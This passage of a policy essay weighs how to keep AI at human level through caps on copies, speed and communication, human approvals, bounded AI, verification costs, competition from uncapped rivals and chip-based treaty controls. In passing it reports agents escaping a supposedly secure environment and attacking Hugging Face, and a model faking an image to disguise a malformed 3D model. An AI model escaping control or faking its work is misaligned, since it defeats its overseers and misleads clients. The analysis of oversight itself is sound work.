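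Regulators could limit copies by limiting chips. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, which argues for keeping AI as a tool under human control, calls for governments to develop security mechanisms inside chips. But as software improves, the same chips can run more copies. By Li's figures, the number of agents that a given amount of computing power can run grew about 1.8-fold in a year. At that rate, a chip limit that allows 100 copies today would allow more than 300 in two years.

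A ban on communication may cost little. Yubin Kim and colleagues, whose comparison of agent teams now covers six benchmarks, included teams whose members worked separately and only combined their final answers. An operator who bans communication could use such a team or a single agent, whichever does better. On five of the benchmarks, that would have cost the following:

| Task | Best score without communication | Best score with communication | Loss from a ban |
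|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 55% | 63% | 13% |
| Web research | 32% | 35% | 8% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 66% | 5% |
| Software engineering | 52% | 51% | None |
| Game planning | 57% | 35% | None |

These teams had at most four agents, so 1,000 copies might lose more. A ban also can't stop identical copies from all making the same mistake. And it has to hold in practice, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to be working alone.

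Frequent human decisions have a different weakness. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* reports that when a task needs dozens of approvals, users sometimes stop paying attention to them. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can instead show a whole plan for approval and let the user interrupt later. Even new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, a summary of Anthropic's research, adds that experienced users give fewer approvals than new ones but interrupt nearly twice as often. Approval records show an inspector that someone approved an action, but not whether they considered it first.

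### Bounded AI

Bounded AI, a proposal from the research group Convergence Analysis, would be a system that can have large effects, but only inside a chosen domain and within set limits there (Mateusz, *Bounded AI might be viable*, March 2025). It could be superhuman at its own job, but the developer would keep it weak at whatever else it would need to cause a catastrophe.

One example is an AI laboratory assistant that searches for new drugs and tests them on cells or miniature organs. It has to understand the scientific literature and design experiments, but it must not be good at persuading people or at the computer engineering it would need to copy itself elsewhere. A person or a conventional program checks each experiment for safety before it runs.

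Mateusz asks developers to state how far a system's effects are bounded and how far people can interrupt them, both inside and outside the domain. For the laboratory assistant, the four questions might be:

| | Bounded | Interruptible |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the laboratory | How much damage could one bad experiment do? | Can staff stop the experiment in time? |
| Outside the laboratory | Could a harmful drug reach patients? | Could doctors withdraw it before many people took it? |

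The less certain the bounds are, the better people must be able to interrupt the system. Bounds should be stricter outside the domain, because developers usually have less control there.

The answers depend on what Mateusz calls the joint system, which is the model plus the software and people around it. Tools can add to a model's abilities and monitoring can remove some. In the example of 1,000 copies, reach is a property of the model, but speed, numbers and communication are properties of the joint system. A developer who tests only the model therefore learns little about those last three, which help make the workforce dangerous.

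Mateusz concedes that the approach rules out domains that people still understand poorly and where mistakes could be very harmful, including automating AI alignment research. This is a serious loss, because Conjecture and Karnofsky wanted human-level AI largely for that purpose. A bounded system could still do parts of the research whose results people can reliably check.

### Whether a safe and useful range exists

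Bounded AI depends on there being a range of ability that is high enough to be useful and low enough to be safe. Mateusz calls this the "Goldilocks Zone of Capabilities" and leaves open whether it exists. It seems to exist in at least one domain. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is not going to take over the world, and it has been very useful to biologists.

Suppose we could measure a skill from 0 to 100, with U as the lowest useful level and D as the lowest dangerous one. A system can be both useful and safe only if U is below D. For predicting protein shapes, U might be 70 and D 95. For finding flaws in software, U might also be 70 but D only 60, because an attacker can exploit the same flaws that a defender would repair. Any system skilled enough to be useful for finding flaws would then also be dangerous.

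Restrictions on the joint system can sometimes separate the thresholds again. If the flaw-finder could only read source code and send reports to the program's owner, D might rise to 80, and U might rise to, say, 75 because the system could no longer test its findings on a running program. That would leave a narrow safe range if the system couldn't break the restrictions. But breaking restrictions on a computer takes the same skill as finding flaws. The agents in July were doing hacking tasks when they escaped their supposedly secure environment. Confinement is therefore most believable for work such as protein design, where skill at the job helps little with escaping, and least believable for computer security.

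Mateusz accepts that useful and dangerous abilities are hard to separate in many domains, including medical research and psychotherapy. Part of the case for optimism came from the uneven abilities of models at the time, such as OpenAI's o1, which could answer PhD-level questions but couldn't play noughts and crosses perfectly. Mateusz warns that such gaps might not last. A developer can't rely on accidental gaps staying where they are needed, so someone would have to create them deliberately and keep testing for them.

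### What remains of 42,000 workers

The 1,000 copies do the work of 42,000 full-time people. Suppose that each copy must stop after every ten hours of work until a person approves its next step. At ten times human speed, it reaches that point after one hour on the clock. The share of output that survives is

share = 1 ÷ (1 + k × t ÷ h)

where k is the speedup, t is the wait for a decision in hours, and h is the hours of work between decisions. With a wait of six minutes, the share is 91%. The next table adds a limit to human speed and then a limit of 100 copies. Its last column assumes that the program takes 460 person-years to verify, as estimated earlier, and that the work divides perfectly.

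| Limits | Human-equivalent workforce | People needed to make decisions | Time to verify a 200,000-line program |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42,000 | 0 | 4 days |
| A human decision after every ten hours of work | 38,200 | 382 | 4.4 days |
| The same, at human speed | 4,160 | 42 | 40 days |
| The same, with only 100 copies | 416 | 4 | 13 months |

With human decisions alone, the workforce would still be larger than the Max Planck Society, which runs more than 80 research institutes in Germany and employs roughly 25,000 people. At human speed, it would be larger than CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, which has a staff of under 3,000. With all three limits, it would be the size of one large institute, though every member would be a first-rate researcher, whereas most of CERN's staff are engineers, technicians and administrators. It could transform a small regulator, but it would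 need more than 200 years to verify the core of Linux. Keep The Future Human accepts a similar delay when it says that cures for diseases would take longer without AGI.

Waiting for human decisions reduces output only slightly here, and only because the answers come quickly. If each answer took an hour, the copies would lose half their output. If the people making the decisions worked only office hours, the copies would be idle most of the week and do the work of fewer than 10,000 people. Copies running at human speed would lose only 9% of their output if each answer took an hour.

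The speed limit removes about nine-tenths of the output but adds little safety if the stops for human approval work. At any speed, each copy can do at most ten hours of work before a person must approve it, so 1,000 copies can have at most 10,000 hours of unapproved work between them. Cutting the number of copies to 100 reduces that to 1,000 hours. A speed limit mainly protects against the stops failing, for instance because reviewers approve steps without reading them.

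Limiting copies may also reduce output less than the table implies, because the gains from adding agents can level off or reverse, as in several studies cited by *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026). Liang (2026) argues in *The Novelty Bottleneck* that in research where each insight depends on the last, extra copies add little but faster thinking still helps. For such work, 100 fast copies would be better than 1,000 slow ones, although both groups do about the same number of hours of work.

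### People as the last bottleneck

Six minutes may be enough to approve a next step, but not to check ten hours of work. *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks, has measurements of how long checking takes. Experts reported needing 404 minutes for an average task, and took 109 minutes to assess a model's version. GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as the experts, so it needed about 4.5 minutes. Its work was better than the expert's 39% of the time. If an expert reviews every result and redoes the other 61%, the average task takes

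4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes

which is only 1.12 times as fast as working without AI. Even if the model never failed, review would limit the gain to 3.6, as Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, points out. The experts were assessing each task for the first time, and would probably get faster with practice.

At that rate, checking ten hours of work would take 2.7 hours. If the 1,000 copies waited for a full check each time, they would do the work of about 11,000 people and need about 3,100 people to check it.

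Catalini and colleagues argue that human checking will become the main limit on the whole economy. In their model, AI labour adds to useful output only if people can afford to verify it. If they can afford to verify a tenth of the work, 42,000 AI workers count as 4,200. The cost of verification depends on the expert's wage and experience, and on how long the outcome takes to appear. A programmer learns of some errors within milliseconds, but an investor may wait years to learn whether a decision was right. Since the supply of experts grows slowly, Catalini and colleagues expect people to check samples rather than everything.

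Some unverified work still seems useful. When experts re-examined the tasks GPT-5 had lost in *GDPval*, they most often called its work acceptable but not as good as the human's. They rated only about 3% of the failures catastrophic. Unverified work can be well worth having when mistakes do little harm, so the verification bottleneck matters most when mistakes could do serious harm.

Lijo works out where that line falls. Suppose it takes five minutes on average to find an error if there is one, ten minutes to repair it, and 600 minutes to deal with it if nobody finds it. Checking is then worthwhile only if the share of drafts with an error is above

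5 ÷ (600 − 10) = 0.85%

Testers would need to see 352 drafts in a row without an error to show, with 95% confidence, that a model's error rate was below this threshold. If a missed error lost people ten million minutes, or about 80 working years, the threshold would be one error in two million drafts, and testers would need to see six million drafts without an error. People could therefore soon stop checking a model's routine letters, but not its experiments with dangerous viruses.

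### How far automatic checks help

Companies are unlikely to hire reviewers without limit. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) predicts that they will automate low-risk checks and save people's attention for high-risk ones. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) describes a further step, in which AI systems check one another and people audit only the uncertain or most consequential cases.

A proof checker applies fixed rules, so it doesn't have an AI reviewer's blind spots. Catalini and colleagues count mathematical proofs as easy to verify, since people can confirm the answer without understanding how the AI found it. They contrast proofs with thalidomide, which chemists could make before biologists could verify its long-term effects.

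Their model also shows how much better checks could raise a limit on numbers. If society will tolerate an amount X of harmful unchecked work, then

largest permitted AI workforce = X ÷ ((1 − a) × (1 − v))

where a measures how well the AI's aims match what people want, from 0 to 1, and v is the share of its work that people can afford to verify. Suppose X is the work of ten people and a is 0.99. If v is 50%, the limit is 2,000 workers. If automatic proofs raise v to 95%, the limit rises to 20,000. The full 42,000 would require checks on nearly 98% of the work. Nobody knows how to measure a, however, so a regulator couldn't yet set a limit this way.

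Even with perfect automatic checks, people must still decide what the work should achieve. In one of Liang's illustrations, where a tenth of the decisions in a task are new to the AI, human effort is 17% of the size of the task without automatic checks and 4% with them. For a workforce of 42,000, the checks would reduce the number of people needed from about 7,100 to 1,700. Liang assumes that human effort grows in proportion to the task, but concedes that this might not hold if the AI can learn what its user wants as it works. A capped system might be able to learn this, as a good employee does, but it would then be making decisions that the limit was meant to reserve for people.

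Proofs could also help to enforce the limits. Keep The Future Human suggests proving that a system has certain properties, such as an off-switch that works. Existing proofs cover ordinary software, so the software around a model is a more realistic target than the model. A proof might show, for example, that this software never carries out an action without a recorded approval, but it could not show that the person who approved the action understood it.

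## Competition from AI without a cap

Limits on speed, number of copies and communication reduce what a capped workforce can do, and its competitors may not adopt any of these limits. The argument that capped systems would lose to uncapped ones has four steps.

1. An uncapped system can do every job that a capped one can, and some that it can't.
2. Its operator can buy the same speed, copies and hours.
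3. Companies and states therefore choose the uncapped system.
4. Developers who keep a cap lose customers and money until they drop the cap or stop mattering.

The second step is easy to overlook because the 1,000 copies in the example have an enormous advantage over people, but a rival can run 1,000 copies of something better at the same speed. The model announced in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), for example, has a fast mode that generates text up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the usual price. The third step is less secure, because it holds only if buyers have a use for the extra ability and the price isn't too high.

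Readers raised this objection under Conjecture's 2023 post on cognitive emulation, in which the company acknowledged taking a slower path. One asked whether the design could compete with ordinary deep learning and, if not, whether the plan relied on lawmakers banning everything else. Another thought even a project aiming only to stay within five years of the best AI should have started much earlier. A third expected some ordinary AI to become useful for alignment research first, and dangerous AI to follow before cognitive emulation could catch up.

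One reader replied that a competitor joined the race to sequence the human genome about seven years late, used a different technology, and finished at about the same time. But that competitor had a faster method, while Conjecture was proposing a slower one. Conjecture has since wound down, which is consistent with the objection but doesn't prove it, since companies fail for many reasons.

### Three ways to fall behind

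| Disadvantage | Cause | When it disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Lower quality per copy | The cap on reach | The job needs no more than human ability |
| Higher cost of building | Making the system's reasoning readable | A law sets the cap and allows ordinary opaque models |
| Time lost to approval | Waiting for human decisions | Automatic checks are enough, or rivals have to wait too |

Cognitive emulation has all three disadvantages. A legal limit on the ability of ordinary models would have only the first, unless the law also required human approval.

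Building costs matter because AI prices fall quickly. At the 13-fold yearly fall that Epoch AI measured, if a readable system took a year longer to reach some level of ability, rivals would already be selling that level for a thirteenth of the original price. A readable system that arrived on time but needed five times as much computing per job would be at the same disadvantage as one that arrived seven and a half months late.

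Waiting for approval usually reduces output less. The copies in the example lose only 9% of their output if they wait six minutes after every ten hours of work. But in a contest that lasts minutes, such as a fight over a computer network, a rival working at ten times human speed gets an hour of work done during each wait.

### Evidence from Go and chess

Go provides a clean comparison between learning from people and learning without them. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind trained two networks of the same design (*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, 2017). One learned to predict the moves of strong human players. The other, AlphaGo Zero, started with random moves and learned only by playing against itself. The network trained on human games remained better at predicting human moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training.

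After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, using four of Google's AI chips to the older program's 48. A larger version, trained for 40 days, then won 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, which used almost the same algorithm but was first trained on human games. Master had already exceeded human ability, winning 60 online games in a row against leading professionals. Its defeat suggests that human examples can hold a system back even when it is not capped at human ability.

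McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) built a chess engine called Maia to play like people (*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*). They trained nine versions, one for each rating level from 1100 to 1900, each on 12 million online games between players at that level. Maia predicted a little over half of these players' moves, while Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, predicted about 40% at best. But Maia plays like an amateur, and Stockfish would beat it almost every time.

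Maia is deliberately weak, so it is a poor guide to a cap at the level of the best human ever. Magnus Carlsen's record rating is 2882, and the best engines are rated around 3600, though the comparison is rough because the ratings are on separate scales. With a gap of about 700 points, a copy of Carlsen at his peak would score slightly less than 2% against the engines. The evidence from Kasparov's exhibitions suggested a tenfold speedup is worth about 130 points to a human player, which would raise the copy's score to just under 4%. If each further tenfold speedup added as much, the copy would need to think about 200,000 times as fast as Carlsen to match the engines.

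Having many players helped more in a game that Kasparov played against the rest of the world in 1999. More than 50,000 people took part over the whole game, though far fewer voted on any one move. The World had 24 hours for each move and several strong young players to advise it. Kasparov won a close and difficult game after four months and 62 moves. Most of the voters would have lost quickly on their own, so the crowd was far better than its typical member but not better than the best player. A crowd of identical copies would have had fewer different ideas to vote on.

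Playing like a human and playing well don't always conflict. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, let networks trained on human games look ahead, but penalized them for straying far from moves a person would choose. In both chess and Go, the networks became much stronger while predicting human moves at least as well as before. So a developer could make a system stronger and more competitive without making its choices look less human, which means that a human style of play doesn't guarantee human strength.

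### The rise and decline of human-computer chess teams

A capped system that waits for human decisions resembles a chess player who consults an engine but chooses the moves. Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played a match this way in 1998, each using a computer. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, but the match with them ended 3–3. The computers had removed most of his advantage in calculation.

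In 2005, two American amateurs using three ordinary computers won an online chess tournament that allowed any mixture of people and machines. They finished ahead of grandmasters who also used computers. Kasparov concluded that a weak human with a machine and a good process could beat a strong computer alone, or a strong human with a machine and a worse process. For some years people cited this result as a reason to expect human judgement to stay valuable.

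It did not last, because engines kept improving until they were far stronger than any grandmaster, and overruling them seldom helped. A player who overrules the engine ten times in a game and is right three times has made seven moves worse and three better. In recent finals of the world correspondence championship, where players may use engines, nearly every game has ended in a draw.

Human approval could follow the same course in other work, starting as an advantage and becoming a disadvantage. But the comparison with chess understates the value of approval in one respect. A chess player overrules an engine to win more games, whereas a supervisor mainly wants to prevent disasters, and so may be worth having even if supervision lowers the average quality of the work.

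### How far games predict markets

Chess and Go leave a lot of room above human ability, but many jobs do not. Two competent players always draw at noughts and crosses, so a superhuman player has no advantage over a competent human. Payroll is closer to noughts and crosses than to Go, since an accountant who gets everybody's pay right can be beaten only on speed and price. Designing chips is probably more like Go, because nobody is near the best possible design.

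Games also have fixed rules, so a program can practise against itself millions of times without contact with the world. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in its first three days. Most jobs can't be practised this way, as Tom Reed objects. An uncapped negotiator may therefore pass the best humans much later than an uncapped Go player did, which would give a capped negotiator more time.

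Even in Go, the stronger system does not always win. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a leading Go engine. The program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at a superhuman level by leading it into a type of position it misjudged, although human amateurs could beat the program easily. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a similar engine without a computer's help. Capped systems might beat stronger rivals in the same way if they had time to study them before the rivals changed, but commercial models change every few months.

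Markets differ from games mainly in that more than one seller can succeed. A customer who finds the best model too expensive can buy the second best, and its maker still gets paid.

### What a better model is worth

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that shows how much difference one generation of models can make. The test uses 240 freelance projects that clients commissioned and professionals completed, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which a client would find the AI's work at least as good.

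| Results published | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best agent at the launch | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | About 21% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The November scores come from Anthropic. Some of the rise reflects changes in how the models were tested. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that the July models worked with better software, including a second agent that criticized each draft as a demanding client would. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 a project, compared with $50 for the others. Even so, a developer one year behind would have been selling a product that failed on nearly every project, while its rival's product succeeded on two in five.

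A buyer can work out what the better model is worth. If a person has to do the job whenever the AI fails, then

extra value per job = difference in success rates × cost of a failure

If a professional charges $600 for a project, moving from 21% to 41.3% saves an average of $122 per project. Moving from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 saves only $45. If both models had spent their full budgets in the July test, Fable 5 would have cost $100 more, which would have been worth paying only on projects costing more than about $1,330, so it would have been a bad buy for a $600 project.

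General indexes can hide such differences. The Decoder reports that Fable 5 cost twice as much as Opus 4.8 to run through a broad set of tests and scored only 5.7% higher. But Fable 5 succeeded nearly twice as often on the freelance projects. A small lead in average ability can matter a lot on work that the better model is only just able to do.

Buyers also have to notice the difference. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opened and inspected the project files. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its actual 3D model was malformed. The AI judge still ranked the models in roughly the right order, so buyers who rely on such checks would probably choose the right model but expect too much from it.

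These scores measure the disadvantage of being behind, not of being capped at human ability. Human professionals completed every project in the index, and a model gets no extra credit for outdoing them. A capped system with the skills of a good professional in each field would therefore probably beat every score in the table. The index supports the worry that cognitive emulation would arrive late, but not that human-level ability would be too little once it did.

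Other tests also suggest that a human-level cap would not yet be the main limit on much office work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the leading models scored 65% on average on tasks Epoch AI's own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research. A month later, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Brand and Burnham (2026) add in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that the freelance projects are clearly defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score would not mean that AI could take over whole jobs.

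### Buyers who accept less than the best

Many companies already choose weaker models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China spent seven months investigating why American firms use Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt. They found these models were spreading because they were cheap, customizable and performed close enough to the best models.

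IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives examples from the committees' report. Airbnb uses customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen for about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another version to summarize about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash, a food delivery company, had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer, since the models are free to download and run on computers in the United States.

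The same formula shows why this can be sensible. Suppose the best model, Fable 5.2, would handle half a percentage point more of Airbnb's exchanges correctly, and each failure costs $5 because an employee has to step in. Fable 5.2 is then worth 2.5 cents more per exchange than the weaker model. At its list price, it costs 4.4 cents for an exchange with 3,000 tokens of input and 500 of output, so it would be a bad buy even if the weaker model cost nothing to run.

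The cheaper models have also affected their rivals' prices. *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* (Liu, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI was cutting the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and Anthropic had dropped a plan to charge more for Sonnet 5. States also sometimes have priorities other than getting the most capable model. *China Is Running a Different AI Race* (Osaji, 2026) argues that Beijing puts wide adoption of cheap models ahead of having the most powerful one, though it still invests in better models.

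This is good evidence against the third step of the competition argument, but weaker evidence that capped systems would sell. Chinese models make up for being less able by being cheaper, but a cognitive emulation would probably be both less able and more expensive. The committees attribute part of the low price to state support and to copying from American models, and a capped developer could not count on either. Chinese models also keep improving, so a customer who accepts their six-month lag might not accept a capped system's lag, which would grow every year. An ordinary model held at human level by law would be a closer match to the Chinese models, because its developer could devote all its resources to making it cheaper.

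Customers may also keep the AI they already use. DoorDash estimated that it could take six months to replace one Chinese model built into a larger system. Early adoption would give a capped system some protection against a better rival, but it would also protect an uncapped system.

The buyers who do want the best models are concentrated in strategically important fields. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026) that Fable 5.2 is already too expensive to be worth using for many tasks. They therefore designed their test around the fields where they think leading models are most valuable, including chip design, cybersecurity, biology, quantitative trading and AI research itself. A developer that capped its AI at human ability could keep most of its customers but lose nearly all the buyers who want the best models.

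### Contests where second place counts for little

A company with the second-best accounting software can make a good profit, whereas a country with the second-best air force may lose the war. Economists often describe such contests with the formula

chance of winning = s^m ÷ (s^m + 1)

Here, s is one side's strength divided by its rival's, and m measures how decisive a difference in strength is. Suppose the capped side is 80% as strong as its uncapped rival.

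| Decisiveness (m) | Capped side's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 1 | 44% |
| 5 | 25% |
| 20 | 1% |

The same shortfall is a minor disadvantage in the first row of the table, but in the last row it almost certainly means losing. Most ordinary commerce belongs near the top. Trading that depends on speed belongs near the bottom, because the first to react takes the profit.

Numbers can make up for lower quality in some military contests. The engineer Frederick Lanchester argued in 1916 that when every fighter can aim at any opponent, a force's strength is the quality of each fighter times the square of their number. By this rule, 2,000 capped drones would equal 1,000 that were each four times as effective. The rule applies to battles of attrition, not to contests that depend on intellectual ability. If an uncapped system can find a flaw in a cipher that no human could find, doubling the number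 of capped codebreakers won't help them find it.

Computer security is more mixed than either case, because how capable an attacker must be depends on the victim's defences. The House Homeland Security Committee describes breaches at several large South Korean financial institutions in September and October 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used a freely available hacking tool with a model from DeepSeek. The model was not the best available, but it was enough against those defences. However, a proof that a program can't crash holds against an attacker of any ability, as long as its assumptions are true. A capped workforce could therefore protect the most important software from more capable systems by proving it correct in time.

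Leads in this field can also be short. The committee reports that an American developer found a new open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release only five months earlier. A follower can close such a gap only by continuing to improve, which it can't do once it reaches a cap. Defenders with capped AI would face everyone able to download a model as good as last year's best, rather than a single uncapped rival.

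Research has features of both kinds of competition. Only one team can be first to a patent, but anyone can read a published result, and understanding a discovery usually takes less ability than making it. A laboratory with capped AI could therefore use much of what its uncapped rivals publish. It would be at a serious disadvantage where rivals keep results secret, as AI companies often do with their methods and armies do with weapons.

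### When the disadvantage grows

A fixed disadvantage is often tolerable. If a capped hospital assistant makes a clinic 20% less productive than an uncapped one would, the clinic still treats patients, and it is no worse off next year than this year. The disadvantage compounds when the leader can use its lead to improve faster. If the leader's output grows at rate g and the follower's at rate h, then after t years

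lead = starting lead × ((1 + g) ÷ (1 + h))^t

Suppose the uncapped side starts 1.25 times as strong.

| Yearly growth, uncapped and capped | Lead after 2 years | Lead after 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 30% and 30% | 1.25 times | 1.25 times |
| 40% and 30% | 1.4 times | 1.8 times |
| 100% and 30% | 3.0 times | 10.8 times |

AI research is the most likely route to the last row, because more capable AI researchers can build still more capable ones. Profits are a slower route, in which a developer with more customers can afford more chips. Hospitals, schools and payroll offices mostly belong in the first row, even if uncapped AI keeps improving, because their work soon stops benefiting from extra ability.

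How long the cap has to last matters as much as how fast the gap grows. Conjecture wanted capped systems only for the acute risk period. If that period lasted two years, a capped programme in the middle row would face a rival 1.4 times as strong and might still finish the defensive work it was built for. In the last row, the rival would be three times as strong, and the programme would probably also need laws or agreements that slowed its rivals.

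## Keeping a cap while rivals exist

In fields where each advance speeds up the next, a developer who caps its AI falls further behind uncapped rivals every year. It can still keep the cap if it finishes its work before the gap matters, if its rivals accept the same limit, or if it has so many more resources that their better systems don't make up the difference.

### A lead longer than the task

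A developer or country that keeps a cap alone succeeds only if

time for the strategic task + time for others to adopt the result < lead

The lead is the time from the day the capped systems start work to the day a rival can build AI that escapes human control. It is the time the nearest rival needs to reach the ceiling plus the time it then needs to get from there to such AI.

Suppose the rival is three months from the ceiling and will need another six months after that, giving the developer a nine-month lead. The 1,000 copies take four days to verify each of 20 widely used programs, or 2.6 months in all, and the owners then need five months to install the repairs. The total is 7.6 months, so the plan works with six weeks to spare. If the developer also holds the copies to human speed and makes them wait for approvals, for safety, the proofs alone take 26 months and the plan fails.

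Actual leads are short. In a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Dario Amodei writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The time from the ceiling to dangerous AI may be short too. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that superhuman AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. It defines these as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

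In mathematics, leading models have probably already passed the best living human. A developer that adopted a human-level cap today would therefore start behind its rivals in that field. A developer that has a lead would also lose it if a rival stole its model.

### What Microsoft and Anthropic have done alone

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. The 37-page document is meant to keep people in control of superintelligence and to guide development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), Microsoft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Its models must accept shutdown, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules.

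A model could be superhuman at everything and still follow Microsoft's draft code, so the code isn't a cap at human level. It shows that a company is willing to put control first in writing, before it has lost anything by doing so. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. Its commitment will face a harder test when its model gives up on a job that a competitor's model finishes by bending a rule.

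Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January. (Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text.) In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reports that the company mainly wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no security incident prompted the delay. This isn't a human-level cap either, since Anthropic still intends to train the model.

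The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, modelled the effect. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median delay of two to three days in the arrival of dangerous capabilities, or 5% to 7% of the six weeks, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues. For the same reason, the six-week delay probably shortens Anthropic's technical lead by much less than six weeks, although its customers will have to wait longer for the next model.

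A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether this was really a pause, since a company that had just finished pretraining might spend the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that if the pause were a cover for racing ahead, somebody would blow the whistle.

As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop better ones. This may matter more, because the waits add up. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model and finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The effect is limited because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

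Another commenter under the post explained why a worried company might not stop. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 80% if that company builds advanced AI quickly and 60% if somebody else does. Stopping alone then lowers the chance. But every company can do this calculation with itself as the careful one, and then nobody stops. A joint slowdown avoids this problem, since it only has to give a better than 80% chance of a good outcome.

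In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together.

### A cap set by treaty

Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) contains one of the most detailed plans for a shared cap. Aguirre, of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, thinks the worst risks come from AI that combines three properties: autonomy (carrying out long tasks without much oversight), generality (working across many fields) and intelligence (performing at the level of human experts). His proposed rules get stricter as a system has more of these properties.

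| System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| Weak in all three | Nothing | Nothing |
| Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on the use |
| Strong in two | Registration | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | Government approval of a safety and security plan | Guaranteed limits on risk, and an off-switch nobody can remove |
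| Above the limits on computing power | Forbidden | Forbidden |

A safety case is a documented argument that a system's risks stay below an agreed level. Developers of systems strong in all three properties would also be liable for any harm, even if they weren't negligent, and their executives could face criminal penalties in the worst cases.

Aguirre wants to hold AI's general ability at roughly the human level, but these rules don't cap individual skills. A program could predict protein shapes far better than any biologist. A general agent would need approval even if it were only as good as an expert, and most leading models of late 2026 would probably need approval for this reason.

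The firm limits are on computing power, with 10^27 operations allowed for training a model and 10^20 operations a second for running one. When Aguirre wrote, no developer had trained a model with as many as 10^27 operations. A cluster working at the maximum permitted rate would reach the training limit in 116 days.

If each human-speed mind takes 10^15 operations a second, the 1,000 copies in the example need 10^19 operations a second, a tenth of the running limit. The plan would therefore allow at most 10,000 such copies in one system. Its cap restricts speed and the number of copies together, while Conjecture's restricts neither.

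Checking is feasible, Aguirre argues, because so few companies make advanced chips. Each chip could hold a secret key for signing messages, which would allow several kinds of control:

- **Location.** An inspector's station sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within two milliseconds puts the chip less than 300 kilometres away.
- **Connections.** A chip links only to others on an approved list, which limits the size of a cluster.
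- **Metering.** A chip stops after a set amount of computing until it receives a new permit.

The United States would first ask companies to stop any training run above the limit and would register runs above 10^25 operations. It would then negotiate a treaty with China and the other countries that make advanced chips. An international agency would receive usage reports directly from the hardware, and countries outside the treaty would have trouble buying the best chips.

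### How better algorithms erode the limits

A limit on computing power is only a rough substitute for a limit on ability, and the substitute gets worse as methods improve. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a given performance fell 2.5-fold a year. If the yearly gain is r, then after t years the same level of ability needs a limit of

10^27 ÷ r^t

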